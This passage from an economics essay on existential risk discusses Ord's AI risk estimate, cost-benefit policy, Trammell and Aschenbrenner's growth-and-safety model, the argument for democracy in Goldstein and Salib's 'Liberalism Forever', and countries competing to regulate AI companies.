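Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI is the least certain part. He multiplied a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20 percent chance that it ends in existential catastrophe. If the true figure is 1 percent, the average American's risk falls by about half, and the general case for prevention still holds. The case for spending on AI in particular depends much more on his estimate being roughly right, and on how much the money would reduce the risk.

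Shulman and Thornley avoid basing their argument on future people because voters wouldn't accept the policies that would follow. If governments treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and be much easier to pass.

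That is plausible when the risk is as high as 1 percent a decade. For small risks, the two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for the product with a one-in-100-million chance of causing extinction.

Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out measures that mainly help later generations. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge that would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. It offers most living people little protection, so it does badly on a test that counts only their safety. They want governments to build such refuges when voters are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

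A national government may also leave out foreigners, as the US did when it counted only Americans' skin cancers from thinner ozone. In the worked example, the risk costs each living person $10, or about $3.4 billion for 340 million Americans. If all the firm's owners and customers were American, they would gain $5 billion. A US government that counted only living Americans would let the firm carry on, although it does $82 billion of expected harm to the world.

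### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Future people might still benefit if living people became rich enough to buy a lot of safety for themselves. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. The planner can have any discount rate. New technology makes people richer but also raises the danger unless the planner responds.

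In their model, people consume *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows. The yearly chance of catastrophe is proportional to

*A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

with *β* greater than both *α* and 1. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and the planner does nothing, the danger doubles. If the planner instead halves *x*, people consume as much as before, while the danger is multiplied by 2 × ¼ and so falls by half. Society can also take part of the gain as consumption. If consumption rises by 20 percent when technology doubles, the danger still falls by 28 percent.

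Rich people have good reason to accept such a bargain. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, and they put a higher money value on their lives. An impatient planner might therefore allow the risk to rise while people are poor and cut it steeply once they are rich.

The risk has to keep falling for humanity to have any chance of lasting indefinitely. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and no chance of surviving forever. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent and halves every 50 years, the chance of surviving forever is about 93 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that the planner's choices make this chance greater than zero if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, but the chance could still be small, such as 1 percent.

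Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. In the last example, if society moved through the same stages twice as fast, the risk would halve every 25 years and the chance of survival would rise to about 96 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman advise going slowly, but they consider delaying one technology that may be dangerous, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up all technologies together, including vaccines and other protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that holding back particular technologies may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

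Their conclusion also depends on governments responding to the danger. If safety policy improves only slowly, regardless of the danger, faster technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. The conclusion is also weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from living with it. For example, if each new invention carries a fixed risk, inventing everything sooner doesn't change the total risk.

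Real economies have no such planner. As people get richer, the expected harm of the product in the worked example rises in money terms, and so does the tax the firm ought to pay. But unless a government collects that tax, the firm's incentive to be careful grows only with its owners' fear for their own lives.

### Whether democracies look further ahead than owners

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, are optimistic that governments will make such corrections. They argue that markets, with democracies to fix market failures, are the best institutions for managing even the far future. They write that Karl Marx correctly saw problems in early industrial capitalism but failed to foresee how markets and elected governments would respond. They think people who predict disaster from AI may be making the same mistake.

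One argument concerns how leaders stay in power. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million from $1 billion. An elected leader who needs 50 million supporters can give each only $20 from the same sum, so she does better to spend it on something everyone can use, such as clean air or research. Safety from extinction is a public good of this kind.

In the worked example, this argument holds better for the world than for a country. Suppose a national leader who needs 75 million votes has $5 billion, enough to buy out the firm. Safety is worth $10 to each supporter, but she could give each one $67 in cash instead. No leader needs the support of four billion people, but one who did could offer each only $1.25 and would do better to buy the safety.

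Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because voters can correct mistakes. People don't have to know the best policy in advance, only to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. This worked reasonably well for the ozone layer, which is recovering. It can't work after extinction, so voters would have to react to near misses or predictions. Past success is also weaker evidence here than it looks, because if an earlier mistake had caused extinction, nobody would be alive to observe it.

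Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining cheaper and external harm easier to measure, so that both private deals and Pigouvian taxes work better. They also think that harms affecting everyone everywhere will be very rare in a large future population spread across space. That may be true later, but humanity now lives on one planet, and extinction is such a harm. Cheaper bargaining also wouldn't let future people take part. Goldstein and Salib accept that asset prices usually don't reflect the interests of people in the distant future, and hope that much longer lives will give the living more reason to care about that future.

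Politicians have reasons to look beyond their own terms, because voters have children, parties expect to compete in later elections, and many people want a government to protect others even when they themselves gain nothing. Critics of government say that politicians look even less far ahead than owners, because the retiring farmer can sell his soil and a politician in her last term has nothing similar to sell. This assumes that she cares only about her own career. If that were true, every politician in a final term would serve the highest bidder, and elections would achieve very little.

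Owners' foresight also doesn't help when the harm falls mostly on other people, as in the worked example. Voters can support a law that binds every firm, even if they are no wiser than shareholders.

### Countries that compete for AI companies

A law binds only the firms within a government's reach. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes a game in which a company can comply with a country's rules, evade them or leave. The company can also share some of its profit with a country that offers weaker rules, which gives that country a reason to keep them weak. ProMarket adds that countries compete for AI investment, and that a strict country may lose access to the newest technology. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with low taxes.

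Suppose a country with 340 million people has a tenth of the customers in the worked example. The firm earns $300 million a year there, so it will leave if a tax or rule costs it more than that. The country's customers then lose $200 million of benefit. If the danger comes from developing the product, everyone in the country still faces the whole risk, so the country is worse off for having acted. If the danger depends on sales, the total risk falls by a tenth, which is worth $340 million to the country's people, so they gain overall.

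A rule works better when it applies to what a company sells in a country rather than to where the company works, because a laboratory can move more easily than its customers can. The EU's AI Act takes this approach by covering foreign companies that sell in Europe. The rule's strength still depends on the size of the market it covers. If ten countries like the one in the example, which together had all the firm's customers, adopted the same rule, the firm could not avoid it by selling elsewhere.

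Governments may hesitate to agree on such a rule when they see AI as a source of national power. Lancieri expects that if one country's gain looks like another's loss, each may favour its own industry and provoke the others to do the same. A state that fears coming second has much the same reason to keep developing AI as the firms in Tan's race, and there is no higher government to tax it for the risk it creates for everyone else.
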